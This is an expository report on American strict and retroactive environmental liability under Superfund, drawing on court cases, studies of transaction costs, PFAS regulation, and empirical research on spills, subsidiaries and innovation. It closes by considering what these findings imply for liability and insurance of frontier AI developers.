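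In December 1980, Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA), known as the Superfund law, with support from both parties. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the programme, and a trust fund, the original "Superfund", pays for clean-ups when nobody responsible can pay. CERCLA covers clean-up costs and damage to natural resources, but not illness or lost property value, so neighbours who want compensation for those must sue under other laws.

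### Who has to pay

Four classes of people and companies can be liable:

- the current owner or operator of the site;
- anyone who owned or operated it at the time of the dumping;
- anyone who arranged for the disposal or treatment of the waste, usually the company that produced it;
- any haulier who chose the site and took the waste there.

A company that buys a factory can owe money for waste that a previous owner buried. The government must show that a hazardous substance escaped or threatened to escape, and that this led to clean-up costs. A company can be liable even if it held a government permit for the dumping.

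The defences are narrow. A defendant escapes liability if the sole cause was an act of God, an act of war or the conduct of a third party. The third-party defence works only if the defendant had no contract with the third party, so a factory will struggle to blame a haulier it hired. The defendant must also have handled the substance carefully and taken precautions against what others might foreseeably do.

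Courts, rather than Congress, established that this liability is strict and joint and several. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Environmental Remediation Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (2025), they relied on the legislative history and on a clause that borrows its standard of liability from the Clean Water Act. The leading decision on shared liability is *United States v. Chem-Dyne Corp.* (1983), from a federal trial court in Ohio. Under its rule, a defendant that proves the harm is divisible pays only for its own part, and otherwise it can owe the full cost. Defendants rarely prove this, because different companies' chemicals tend to mix in the ground. Congress did not change the rule when it amended CERCLA in 1986.

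### A pig farm in Rhode Island

In July 1977 the Picillo family agreed to let part of its pig farm in Coventry, Rhode Island, be used as a waste dump. Thousands of barrels arrived, and later that year a huge fire swept through them. The state and the EPA began cleaning up in 1979. Their workers found trenches full of liquid chemicals and dug up about 10,000 barrels, of which only three or four hundred had markings that might be traceable.

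Rhode Island sued thirty-five defendants to recover its costs, and thirty settled for a total of $5.8 million. Two of the other five won at trial because the state could not prove that their waste was hazardous. The judge held the remaining three jointly and severally liable for the past costs that the settlements had not covered, about $1.4 million with interest, and for any further work the site needed.

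Two of the three, American Cyanamid (the manufacturer in the acrylonitrile case) and the chemical company Rohm and Haas, appealed. Investigators had positively identified only ten Cyanamid drums, all from a phase of the work in which the state spent $995,697.30 to remove roughly 4,500 barrels. If Cyanamid had paid only for those ten, it would have owed about $2,200.

The companies lost in the First Circuit's *O'Neil v. Picillo* (1989). The state could identify ten of Cyanamid's drums, but the judges reasoned that Cyanamid might have sent more. The companies had to account for the uncertainty, and perhaps could have done so only by documenting where their waste went after it left their plants. They denied knowing how it had reached the farm. One Rohm and Haas laboratory had given more than 2,000 drums to a single haulier during the relevant years.

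The EPA had also argued more broadly that a court should not divide the cost of removing barrels even if it could tell whose they were, because the pollution would have been indivisible if the barrels had stayed and leaked. This argument troubled the judges because it would make defendants jointly liable in practically every case, but they did not have to rule on it.

Twelve years after the dumping, the two companies still had to litigate the contribution claim they had filed against seven other parties. The judges acknowledged that such claims only partly relieve the burden of joint liability, because other solvent parties are often hard to find and expensive to sue.

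### How the parties divide the bill

The EPA can order a responsible party to clean up the site, rather than doing the work first and suing later, as Rhode Island did. Refusing can lead to fines and punitive damages. The EPA can also negotiate, which is how most clean-ups are resolved, according to *Examining the Future of PFAS Cleanup and Disposal Policy* (Bowers, 2025), a Congressional Research Service lawyer's testimony to the Senate.

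In a contribution claim, the judge divides the cost using whatever fair factors seem appropriate, most often the amount and type of waste, each party's blame and how much each benefited from the dumping. Carelessness doesn't affect whether a company owes the government money, but it can affect the company's share when the companies divide the bill.

A party that settles with the government gains protection from contribution claims over the matters the settlement covers. The other parties' liability falls by the amount of the settlement, which may be less than the settling party's fair share. If a clean-up costs $10 million and a company responsible for $2 million of it settles for $1 million, the remaining parties owe $9 million instead of $8 million. This encourages parties to settle early, but also gives the remaining parties a reason to dispute the settlement.

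Since 1986 CERCLA has directed the EPA to offer early settlements to parties that contributed little to a site. In 2002 Congress exempted anyone who had sent less than 110 gallons of liquid or 200 pounds of solid material to a site on the EPA's priority list before April 2001. It also exempted households and small businesses that had sent only ordinary rubbish. Other amendments protected lenders, scrap recyclers and some buyers of contaminated land.

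The U.S. Supreme Court gave larger contributors some relief in *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. United States* (2009). A chemical distributor in Arvin, California, had contaminated its own land and an adjoining parcel leased from two railways, then become insolvent. The trial judge roughly estimated the railways' share from three figures. Their parcel covered 19 percent of the site, the lease had lasted for 45 percent of the distributor's time there, and the relevant chemicals on the parcel accounted for two-thirds of the contamination. Multiplying these figures gives about 6 percent, which the judge raised to 9 percent to allow for error. An appeals court held the railways liable for everything, but the Supreme Court accepted the judge's estimate. A defendant therefore needs a reasonable basis for dividing the harm, but not exact records. Without that basis, it can still owe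 the whole bill.

The Court also found Shell, which had sold chemicals to the distributor, not liable. As Bowers explains, a company does not "arrange for disposal" merely by selling a useful new product that the buyer later disposes of badly. The result resembles that of the handgun cases, in which courts refused to treat selling a gun as the dangerous activity.

Because the railways owed only 9 percent, Shell owed nothing and the distributor was insolvent, the public had to bear most of the rest.

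Officials call these unpaid amounts orphan shares. If the trust fund pays for a long-term clean-up, the state where the site is located normally contributes 10 percent. Taxes on petroleum, chemicals and corporate income originally supplied most of the fund. Congress let these taxes expire at the end of 1995 and increasingly used general tax revenue to cover what polluters could not pay. Laws passed in 2021 and 2022 revived some of the taxes.

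### Clean-ups, lawyers and disputes

By the end of 1991, the EPA had put 1,275 sites on its priority list and completed work at 80 of them. It expected an average site to cost $31 million. By 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, the EPA had listed more than 1,600 sites and removed over 300 after deciding they had met their long-term goals.

Critics have long complained that Superfund money goes to lawyers. Researchers measure this through transaction costs, the money parties spend on deciding who pays rather than on studying or cleaning up the site. The first detailed evidence came from *Superfund and Transaction Costs* (Acton, Dixon and colleagues, 1992), a study by the research institute RAND of spending by four insurers and five industrial companies, each with annual revenue above $20 billion. Transaction costs made up 19 percent of the industrial companies' spending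 at 49 priority sites between 1984 and 1989. For the insurers, the share was 88 percent, or 69 percent counting only closed claims. Insurers and their customers were fighting over whether general liability policies covered these clean-ups.

RAND then looked at smaller companies. *Private-Sector Cleanup Expenditures and Transaction Costs at 18 Superfund Sites* (Dixon, Drezner and Hammitt 1993) surveyed 108 companies and estimated that transaction costs made up 32 percent of private parties' spending at those sites through 1991, with a plausible range of 20 to 44 percent. Companies with less than $100 million in revenue averaged 60 percent, and larger ones 15 to 19 percent. The difference seemed to be due less to size itself than to smaller companies' tendency to have contributed less of the waste, since a party with a small share of the clean-up still has to hire a lawyer.

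*Legal Expenses for Cleanup-Related Activities of Major U.S. Corporations* (1994), a survey by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found a similar pattern among 367 large companies that reported their Superfund costs since 1987. The typical company had spent about a third of those costs on legal expenses. The share was 46 percent for companies that had only ever been minor contributors and 28 percent for those with a major role at three or more sites. Contribution claims were part of the reason, since 71 percent of the companies had sued other private parties or been sued by them. Only 170 of the 570 sites that the companies described in detail had good records of who had dumped what.

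Adding insurers raises the total. Dixon (1994), in *Fixing Superfund*, calculated that 36 percent of the roughly $11.3 billion that private parties and insurers had spent through 1991, or about $4 billion, went to transaction costs. Acton (1995), in *Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act*, testimony for the Congressional Budget Office, also counted government spending and put the overall share at 27 percent.

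Acton, who had led the first RAND study, also explained why some of the higher figures were misleading. In the survey of 108 companies, transaction costs averaged 62 percent of each company's spending but only 21 percent of the companies' combined spending, because a few large companies spent most of the money and spent it mainly on clean-up. He thought the estimate of 32 percent for the 18 sites was also too high, because half of those sites had more than 50 responsible parties, far more than in a representative sample.

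At the 18 sites, transaction costs made up 51 percent of spending before the first detailed study of the contamination began and 20 percent once the main clean-up was under way, so the share should fall as a site nears completion. Acton expected it to end in the low 20s for those sites, while Dixon forecast 23 to 31 percent for all private spending, including by insurers. Roughly a quarter is a reasonable estimate for the life of a clean-up, but it is based on data from Superfund's first fifteen years.

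### Whether the polluters paid

Superfund liability did raise private money for clean-ups. In the early 1990s, responsible parties carried out nearly three-quarters of the engineering designs and major clean-ups at priority sites. Acton estimated that their work saved the government $2 billion a year, more than the EPA's entire 1995 Superfund budget of $1.4 billion. Private companies also seemed to do the same work for about 13 percent less than the government, presumably because they were spending their own money.

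Acton estimated that 70 percent of all Superfund liability was retroactive, arising from activities before 1981. If Congress had waived liability for those activities that were legal at the time, the government would have needed another $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion a year to keep clean-ups going at the same pace. Private parties would have saved $200 million to $500 million a year in transaction costs.

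Someone has to pay for a clean-up under any liability rule, so forgiving old conduct would only have moved that cost to taxpayers. Disputes add a further cost without cleaning up anything. On Acton's figures, retroactive liability cost the country several hundred million dollars a year in disputes to make companies rather than taxpayers pay more than $1 billion. Private clean-up work was cheaper, which offset part of the cost of the disputes. Whether the rest was worth spending depends on how much it matters that polluters pay.

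It also depends on whether those who paid were the polluters. According to Acton, supporters say that people who helped create a mess should clean it up, while opponents reply that the shareholders and employees of the 1960s have moved on and that much of the saving from cheap dumping went to customers through lower prices. Much of the dumping was also legal. In a 1993 survey, the EPA's own site managers thought the activities that caused the contamination had definitely or probably been illegal at only 35 percent of sites, and were unsure about another 18 percent.

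Spence (2002), in *The Never Ending Story*, adds the complaint that the EPA went after the companies with the most money, even when they had contributed little of the waste, and made them cover the shares of insolvent companies. Republicans in Congress tried repeatedly in the 1990s to end or narrow retroactive liability but won only piecemeal exemptions. Constitutional challenges have mostly failed too.

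The claim that liability made Superfund slow is harder to assess. The program completed only 80 of 1,275 sites in eleven years, and lawsuits could well have contributed to that poor record. But contaminated groundwater takes a long time to clean up even when everyone agrees about who should pay, and Dixon and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how much of the delay liability caused.

The evidence on fairness to minor parties is more damaging. These parties often spent as much on lawyers as on the clean-up, and Congress waited more than twenty years to exempt the smallest of them. If the original law had exempted parties below a fixed threshold, it might have prevented many of these legal disputes at little cost to the trust fund.

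### PFAS and the present position

Superfund liability is still expanding. In April 2024 the EPA designated PFOA and PFOS as hazardous substances. They are two of the most common PFAS, a large family of long-lasting chemicals with many uses, including in firefighting foam. Exposure to some PFAS may harm people's health. About 800 substances were already designated as hazardous because other environmental laws listed them, but the EPA had never used its own power under CERCLA to add one.

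The designation allows the EPA to make responsible parties clean up the two chemicals or pay for the work, even if the pollution happened before 2024. Other people who pay for a clean-up can also sue to recover their costs. The designation does not itself order a clean-up or make anyone liable.

Many of the potential defendants never made PFAS. Water utilities and landfills receive the chemicals in other people's waste, and fire departments sprayed them in foam. The EPA has said that it does not intend to pursue public water and sewage systems, storm sewers, public landfills, public airports, fire departments, or farms that spread treated sewage on their fields. But the EPA can change this policy, and it does not bind anyone else. A chemical company that has paid for a clean-up could still bring a contribution claim against a town's landfill unless a settlement protects the town. The EPA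 has promised to use settlements to provide this protection, but Bowers had found no example by November 2025.

PFAS manufacturers can be liable for pollution from their own factories, but after *Burlington Northern* they are probably not liable under CERCLA merely for selling PFAS to somebody who released it. A fire department could therefore be liable for spraying foam even if the company that sold the foam was not. Plaintiffs have more often sued the manufacturers under tort law and state environmental laws.

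The waste industry, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and others challenged the designation in court. They complained of a flawed cost-benefit analysis and too little time for public comment (Quinn, 2026, *Judges reject waste sector challenge to EPA's PFAS hazardous designation*). They also argued that the EPA had to show that a release would cause substantial danger. On 18 August 2026, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit rejected all the challenges in *Chamber of Commerce v. EPA* (2026). According to the law firm Nutter's newsletter, *Environment & Energy Insights (August 2026)* (2026), the judges pointed out that CERCLA covers substances that "may" present a substantial danger.

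### Why the record cannot settle deterrence

Court files, budgets and surveys are good evidence of who paid, how much and how long it took. No records show how much waste companies would have dumped if the law had been different, so deterrence is harder to measure.

Acton expected few new Superfund sites because CERCLA had made companies more careful and because they also had to comply with the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, a separate law that regulates hazardous waste from its creation to its disposal. Both laws affected the same companies during the same years, so researchers could not tell from a fall in new sites which law had worked.

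The number of sites is also a poor measure of dumping. Fear of liability leads buyers and lenders to investigate land before a sale, which can uncover old waste. CERCLA could therefore increase the number of known sites even while companies dumped less.

Retroactive liability also could not have made the earlier dumping more careful. Dixon and colleagues list more careful disposal as a possible benefit of Superfund's approach, but they point out that liability for future conduct would be enough to encourage it. Testing whether liability has made disposal more careful would require comparing similar companies that faced different liability rules. Many states have passed their own clean-up laws, and the differences among them offer one way to do this.

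## Statistical studies of liability, precaution and innovation

In 1987, twenty-seven US states held polluters strictly liable under state versions of Superfund, and by 1995 forty did. The others relied on negligence. The economists Anna Alberini and David Austin used these differences to test whether strict liability makes companies more careful with chemicals.

### Chemical spills and state law

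*Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998) uses EPA records to count chemical spills at factories and other fixed sites in every state from 1987 to 1995. It adjusts for each state's amount of manufacturing and mining, population density and several other features. States with strict liability generally had 30 to 70 percent more spills than similar states that relied on negligence.

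This does not necessarily mean that strict liability caused spills, because people in those states may have reported more of them, or the states may have had more dangerous industries. When Alberini and Austin adjusted for the mix of industries, the gap disappeared for solvents but remained for ammonia and chlorine. They also estimated separate models for the two groups of states. For a state with average numbers of small and large plants, these models predicted 9.5 acid spills a year under strict liability and 10.9 under negligence, a difference too small to mean much. Part of the original gap therefore came from strict-liability states having more plants, including more small ones.

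Another possibility is that states adopted strict liability because they already had a bad record. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, tested this using the number of people injured in spills. States with more spills and injuries in one year were indeed more likely to have strict liability the next. A simple comparison would then blame the law for the problem that led to it. Their estimates reversed when they allowed for this:

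| Method | Injuries under strict liability, compared with negligence |
|---|---|
| Adjust for industry, population and other state features | More than twice as many |
| Also adjust for lasting differences between states | About 40 percent more |
| Model each state's choice of liability rule | About half as many |

For the last estimate, Alberini and Austin calculated how likely each state was to have strict liability, given its past spills, industries, education levels, budget and voting, and used this likelihood in place of the state's actual law. In a separate calculation covering only the strict-liability states, injuries fell by about 10 percent over five years, a much slower improvement than one might infer from the table. The published version, Alberini and Austin (2002), concluded that strict liability reduced both the frequency and severity of releases.

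This is the most direct evidence that strict liability improves safety, but it is fragile. The method works only if the factors that predict a state's law affect injuries through that law alone. Past spills probably don't meet this condition. For example, if a state adopts strict liability after an unusually bad year, it will probably have fewer injuries the next year whatever the law says. The 1999 draft also reports that the software could not calculate the correct margins of error, so the draft uses a general-purpose substitute.

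States that kept negligence may have differed in other ways. In *On and Off the Liability Bandwagon*, Alberini and Austin suggest that some had less money to deal with pollution or did not want to discourage business. Either could affect the number of spills. Because CERCLA already imposed strict liability everywhere for the clean-ups it covered, the studies measure only what a state law added to the federal one. By 1995, 34 of the 40 strict-liability states also had joint and several liability, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two rules.

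### Small plants and hazardous work

Shavell's judgment-proof theory predicts that strict liability will have less effect on companies with few assets, and the spill data are consistent with this. In the 1999 draft, a 1 percent increase in the number of small manufacturing plants was associated with a 1.24 percent increase in injuries in strict-liability states, while the number of larger plants had no clear association with injuries. In negligence states, a 1 percent increase in the number of larger plants was associated with a 1.73 percent increase in injuries.

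Alberini and Austin suspect that large companies responded to strict liability by handing dangerous work to smaller ones. They give the example of Allied Chemical, which in 1973 subcontracted production of the pesticide Kepone to a company owned by two of its former employees. Kepone dust covered the floor of the subcontractor's plant, and both companies illegally discharged the chemical into the James River in Virginia. The EPA fined the subcontractor $3.8 million, but the company was worth only $32 by then.

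The data cannot show how often this happens. They class a plant as small if it had fewer than 20 employees, even though it might belong to a company worth billions, and they rarely identify who was responsible for a spill. Small plants rose from 67 to 70 percent of all manufacturing plants over the period, so strict liability did not produce a large number of new ones. The 2002 version suggests instead that small firms in strict-liability states specialised in riskier processes.

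Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, found more small firms as changes in the law made it easier for workers to recover money for illnesses caused by hazardous chemicals. According to Marchand (2016), in *Does Tort Reform Matter in Environmental Outcomes?*, they compared firms' entry into more and less hazardous industries using data from the 1950s to the 1970s, and estimated that the changes increased the number of small corporations by about 20 percent.

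Marchand points out that courts were also experimenting with joint and several liability at the time, so the estimate may combine the effects of several legal changes. Ringleb and Wiggins counted companies, not workers' exposure to chemicals. A small specialist might handle a chemical more safely than the large company it replaced, although Allied's subcontractor did not.

### Parent companies after *Bestfoods*

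A large company can also limit its losses by putting a dangerous plant in a subsidiary. Before 1998, federal courts in some parts of the United States made a parent company pay for an insolvent subsidiary's Superfund clean-up if the parent controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. Courts elsewhere usually required fraud or some other abuse of the corporate form. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. A parent now pays only if it operated the polluting facility itself or if a court has grounds to disregard the legal separation between the companies.

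*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared plants in regions where parent companies gained legal protection with plants in regions where they already had it. The data covered 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. Because some parents owned plants in both kinds of region, the study could compare plants with the same owner and plants that used the same chemicals.

In the five years after the decision, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They also became 15 to 17 percent less likely to modify their equipment or production processes to reduce pollution. Output and employment did not change measurably, which suggests that the plants took less care rather than produced more. Akey and Appel found the increase mainly among financially weaker subsidiaries, whose parents have the most to gain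 from protection. They found no increase at plants without a parent company, so a general change in local conditions probably does not explain the result.

The pollution estimate depends heavily on the statistical method. Nearly 85 percent of the records show no ground pollution, and zero has no logarithm, so Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logarithms. This common fix can distort the results. A Poisson regression, which can handle zeros directly, gives a decrease of about 5 percent on a reconstruction of the same data. The margin of error runs from a 27 percent decrease to a 25 percent increase, so this estimate neither confirms nor rules out the original finding. The evidence for a reduction in process improvements is firmer, because the researchers recorded only whether a plant had made an improvement and did not need a logarithm.

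According to the Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries*, each extra layer of subsidiaries in a corporate group was associated with 39 percent more toxic emissions. This is weaker evidence than a study of a change in the law would provide, because companies with dirtier operations may have more reason to create subsidiaries.

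### Oil and gas wells

Texas tried to stop small oil and gas producers from using bankruptcy to avoid environmental costs. A 2001 law required producers to buy private cover, such as a bond, for damage they might not be able to pay for. The price of this cover depended on the producer's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association.

In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) found that small producers' environmental record improved substantially and their output fell. Larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production. Some expensive production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks the cost of that production to society may have exceeded its benefits.

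This fits the economic theory well. Producers who had to pay for more of the risk changed both how they worked and how much they produced. But part of the improvement may have come from the worst small producers leaving the business, rather than from the others becoming more careful. The study tests what happens when a company can no longer escape an obligation by going bankrupt, and does not compare strict liability with negligence.

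A producer can also sell a well before having to pay to plug it. Plugging, which seals a well at the end of its life to prevent leaks, typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman's *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* found that low-revenue wells were especially likely to pass to firms with lower revenue. Wells that changed hands then produced about as much as similar wells, but their owners were less likely to plug them. The sales may not have caused all of this difference, because owners may choose to sell the wells that are hardest to plug.

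### DuPont's decision to keep polluting

A company with plenty of money may also decide that causing harm is worth the legal risk. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2017) examined why DuPont kept releasing PFOA from a West Virginia plant that used it to make Teflon. PFOA is one of the two PFAS chemicals that the EPA added to the Superfund list in 2024. DuPont's executives considered reducing the emissions in 1984 but did not, and the pollution eventually cost the company about $1 billion.

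Using internal documents from later lawsuits, Shapira and Zingales argue that polluting was the profitable choice for DuPont, given a reasonable estimate of the chance of getting caught, even though it was very harmful to society. They argue that the decision to pollute did not result from ignorance, bad luck or poor management.

As a simplified example, suppose a company expects to pay $1 billion in thirty years if anyone discovers its pollution, and it discounts future money at 10 percent a year. The $1 billion is then worth about $57 million today. If the chance of discovery is one in five, the expected cost is only about $11 million. The company would not spend $20 million to prevent the pollution, even though it could easily afford the judgment.

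Strict liability alone would not solve this problem, because victims would still have to discover the pollution and connect it to their illnesses. Shapira and Zingales stress that DuPont controlled most of the information that regulators, courts and the public needed. Their study explains how deterrence can fail, but it covers only one company, whose misconduct became public, so it cannot be used to estimate how often deterrence fails.

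### Joint and several liability

Since the 1980s, many states have limited joint and several liability so that each defendant pays only its own share. Marchand compared states before and after these reforms and found that companies released less hazardous waste afterwards, but released more after states limited punitive damages. Marchand also summarises two earlier studies with similar results for joint and several liability. Currie and MacLeod (2008) found fewer complications in childbirth after states limited it, and Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012) found fewer deaths in some important categories of accident.

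Carvell and colleagues suggest an explanation for these results, which may seem surprising because the reforms reduced what some defendants had to pay. Under joint and several liability, a plaintiff tends to sue the richest defendant, which has little reason to bring in a poorer one that could not pay its share. If each defendant pays only its own share, the rich one can pay less by blaming the others. Poorer parties then face more lawsuits and may take more care.

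The evidence is weaker for pollution than for accidents. Marchand's paper is a master's-level essay. Republican legislatures also led the reforms, so the reforming states may have changed other policies that affected pollution. Still, the studies give reason to doubt that making the richest company pay always produces the most care overall.

### Research spending and medical implants

Liability can encourage research into safer products, but it can also make new products too risky to sell. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturers whose products carried different expected liability costs. At the average level of these costs, liability increased spending on research and development relative to sales by 15 percent. The effect became negative only when liability costs were very high.

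Their result contradicts the claim that more liability always reduces innovation. But they compared different industries at around the same time, and an industry that invents many new products may attract more lawsuits for that reason. More research spending also does not necessarily mean safer products.

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines a sudden increase in liability. In the late 1980s, jaw implants containing DuPont's Teflon began to fail in large numbers. The small company that made them went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants soon followed. DuPont generally won, but its defence cost tens of millions of dollars, and it had earned only a few cents from the Teflon in each implant. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped or restricted sales of materials for permanent implants.

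Patents for implants fell by 36 percent relative to patents for other medical devices, but patents for the underlying materials did not fall significantly. Suppliers could keep developing their materials for other customers, while implant makers lost access to the materials they needed. Congress responded in 1998 with a law that protected most suppliers of implant materials from these lawsuits.

This is strong evidence that liability can stop innovation by a company's customers, even if the company has done nothing wrong. Its main weakness is that patents are an imperfect measure of useful innovation. Some of the lost implants might have been as dangerous as the failed ones. Publicity about the injuries may also have discouraged patients and investors, though probably more for some kinds of implant than for others.

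*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that liability can encourage innovation in medical devices. When states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, inventors applied for fewer device patents, particularly in fields where malpractice claims were common. Doctors who face lawsuits have a reason to buy devices that make treatment safer. Making AI deployers liable could similarly increase demand for safer models. However, making a developer liable for every use of its model could lead it to withdraw from some uses.

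### Vaccines before and after 1986

Childhood vaccines are the best-known example of liability causing companies to leave a market. Parents sued the makers of the DTP vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, claiming that it had caused brain damage. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), plaintiffs filed nine lawsuits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

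Congress replaced most of these lawsuits with a compensation programme in 1986. A tax on each dose funds it, and people with certain injuries can receive money without proving the manufacturer was at fault. They can still reject the award and sue, but the law protects manufacturers from claims that they should have designed a vaccine differently.

Manufacturers introduced several new childhood vaccines over the following decade, including a whooping-cough vaccine with fewer side effects. It is hard to say how much of this the 1986 law caused, because the science improved during the same years and the federal government began buying far more vaccines. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) studied the law together with two other policies that made vaccines more profitable, and found that new clinical trials for vaccines against the affected diseases increased 2.5-fold.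 This suggests that vaccine makers respond strongly to expected profits, but it does not isolate the effect of liability.

The withdrawals are better evidence than the later recovery. They support Ramakrishnan's point that liability can drive a product off the market even when its benefits greatly exceed its harms. But the manufacturers faced claims, some probably unfounded, under ordinary products liability law, so strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities did not cause the withdrawals.

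### No study isolates retroactive liability

None of these studies separates the effect of retroactive liability from that of strict liability. Alberini and Austin compared strict liability with negligence, but they counted new spills, to which the laws did not apply retroactively. Akey and Appel measured emissions after a court decision that changed who would pay for clean-ups. Boomhower studied whether producers could pay, and the studies of innovation concern current or future products.

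In the *Bestfoods* study, the share prices of parent companies with more plants in the affected regions gained roughly 0.8 to 1.5 percent relative to others in the days around the Supreme Court hearing. Investors may have been valuing relief from the cost of old pollution, lower spending on future precautions, or both. The price change does not show how much each contributed.

The closest test may be Chen's *Redeploying Dirty Assets* (2025), listed in Plausibly Exogenous' *Pollution* (2025). Chen examines how the ability to sell polluted property affects pollution, using a 2002 law that exempted certain buyers of industrial land from liability for earlier contamination. The law changed buyers' liability for past contamination, but it did not make the original polluters newly liable for conduct that had been lawful.

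A proper test would compare companies that all faced strict liability for new conduct, but only some of which also became liable for past conduct. If the companies with retroactive liability later took more care in areas the law did not yet cover, that would suggest they expected legislatures to impose retroactive liability again. If they invested less in new products, that would suggest retroactive liability discouraged innovation. Nobody seems to have run this comparison. The 1986 vaccine programme could not provide it, because Congress used general tax revenue, not charges on manufacturers, to compensate people injured before the programme began.

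### What carries over to frontier AI

The results for small companies do not apply directly to the leading AI developers, which could pay for most ordinary injuries. But a large enough catastrophe would leave even these developers unable to pay for all the harm, much like a small Texas driller, so the Texas study is more relevant to catastrophic AI risks than the difference in company size might suggest.

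Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that a developer could hardly hand the work to a company like Allied's subcontractor. But it could put dangerous tests or an open-weight release in a subsidiary with few assets, while the parent kept the computers and most of the profits. The *Bestfoods* study gives some reason to expect such a subsidiary to take less care. Strict liability for developers would leave this option open unless legislators also specified when parent companies must pay.

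The studies of spills are much less useful for estimating the effect of liability on rare disasters. The EPA's records for 1987 to 1995 included more than 12,000 acid spills, enough for researchers to look for modest changes. If five AI developers each had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster every year, there would be one disaster every 20 years on average. If strict liability halved the risk, there would be one every 40 years, and researchers could wait a lifetime without detecting the difference. They might learn something from smaller and more frequent failures, but a precaution that prevents those does not necessarily prevent a disaster.

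Researchers studying AI liability also have few natural comparison groups. A factory in Ohio can be subject to a different rule from a factory in Michigan, but an AI developer usually sells the same model in both states. If Ohio adopted strict liability, the developer might add safeguards everywhere or stop offering some services in Ohio. The second response would be easier to observe. Researchers could not compare training between the two states, because the developer would have trained the model only once.

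A developer can change a model it hosts within days, whereas a factory may need years to replace its equipment, so some AI precautions could respond to liability faster than pollution did. But lawsuits are slow. DuPont's decision took decades to become expensive, and an AI developer may have replaced a model several times before a court decides whether the original caused an injury. Liability would have to influence developers mainly through what they expected courts to do, and they would have few rulings to guide them.

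The implant study may be the most useful for predicting how liability would affect AI innovation. Like DuPont, a frontier developer supplies a general-purpose product to companies that use it in ways the developer does not fully control. A company that makes diagnostic software for hospitals might pay the developer a few cents for each answer, while one wrong answer could lead to a multimillion-dollar claim. The developer could refuse medical customers and keep improving its models for everyone else. Strict liability might therefore restrict useful applications more than it slowed the development of more capable models, which would disappoint people who want it mainly to reduce catastrophic risk.

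This comparison is limited because DuPont could give up the implant market at almost no cost, whereas medicine could become a large source of income for AI developers. They could also raise their prices or ask hospitals to accept some of the liability. Viscusi and Moore's results suggest that moderate liability could even increase developers' spending on safety research. But their turning point comes from data on manufacturers in the early 1980s, and nobody yet has enough data on AI claims to say whether a frontier developer's expected liability would fall above or below it.

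## How insurers have responded to strict liability

When a company has liability insurance, its insurer pays most of the damages a court awards against it. How strict liability affects the company therefore depends largely on which harms the insurer covers, how it sets the premium and what it requires of the company. Insurers have already made these decisions for polluters, gas stations and nuclear plants, and they are now making them for AI.

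### When insurance makes a company more careful

Suppose a strictly liable blasting contractor causes $10,000 of damage in an average year and could halve it by spending $2,000 a year on heavier mats. Without insurance he buys the mats, because they save him $5,000 in damages. If an insurer covers all his damage for a flat $10,000 a year, he has no financial reason to buy them, because only the insurer would save money. Economists call this moral hazard. If the insurer charges $5,000 to contractors who use the mats and $10,000 to everyone else, buying them saves him money again.

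This works only if the insurer knows which contractors use the mats. It can send inspectors, or refuse to pay for accidents that happen without mats. It can also make the contractor pay a deductible, the first part of each loss, or exclude some kinds of damage from the policy. An exclusion gives him a strong reason to avoid that damage if he could afford to pay for it. Otherwise, his incentive stays weak and his victims have no insurer to collect from.

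A judgment-proof company may take more care if it is insured, because an insurer that has to pay for losses beyond the company's assets will include them in the premium. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) finds that insurance can produce efficient care both where fines fail because small firms go bankrupt and where safety mandates fail because firms ignore them.

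Van der Merwe and colleagues add that a premium is due now, so it may influence a developer more reliably than the speculative risk of a future lawsuit. They also note that some scholars think insurers' monitoring of their customers is overrated. Inspections cost money, and a customer who dislikes them can look for an insurer that inspects less.

### What makes a risk insurable

An insurer that covers 1,000 contractors, each with a 1 percent chance of a $100,000 loss each year, expects ten claims a year and will very rarely get more than 20. It can collect a little over $1 million in premiums and be fairly sure of having enough. If there is instead a 1 percent chance each year that one bad batch of detonators causes all 1,000 losses, the average cost is still $1 million a year, but the insurer needs $100 million available in case it happens.

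Insurers prefer risks that are numerous and independent of one another. They also want enough past losses to estimate future ones, a worst case they can afford, and customers who don't know far more about the danger than they do. They need the law to stay reasonably stable, because they collect premiums years before they pay some of the claims. Superfund made companies liable for pollution that predated the law, which cost insurers heavily on policies they had already sold.

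### Pollution policies before and after 1986

From 1966, the standard American general liability policy covered damage that built up gradually, if the policyholder had neither expected nor intended it. In the early 1970s insurers added a clause that excluded pollution unless its release was "sudden and accidental". When companies became liable under CERCLA, they claimed on these old policies. A manufacturer whose drums had leaked since 1965 might claim on the policies for every year from then on.

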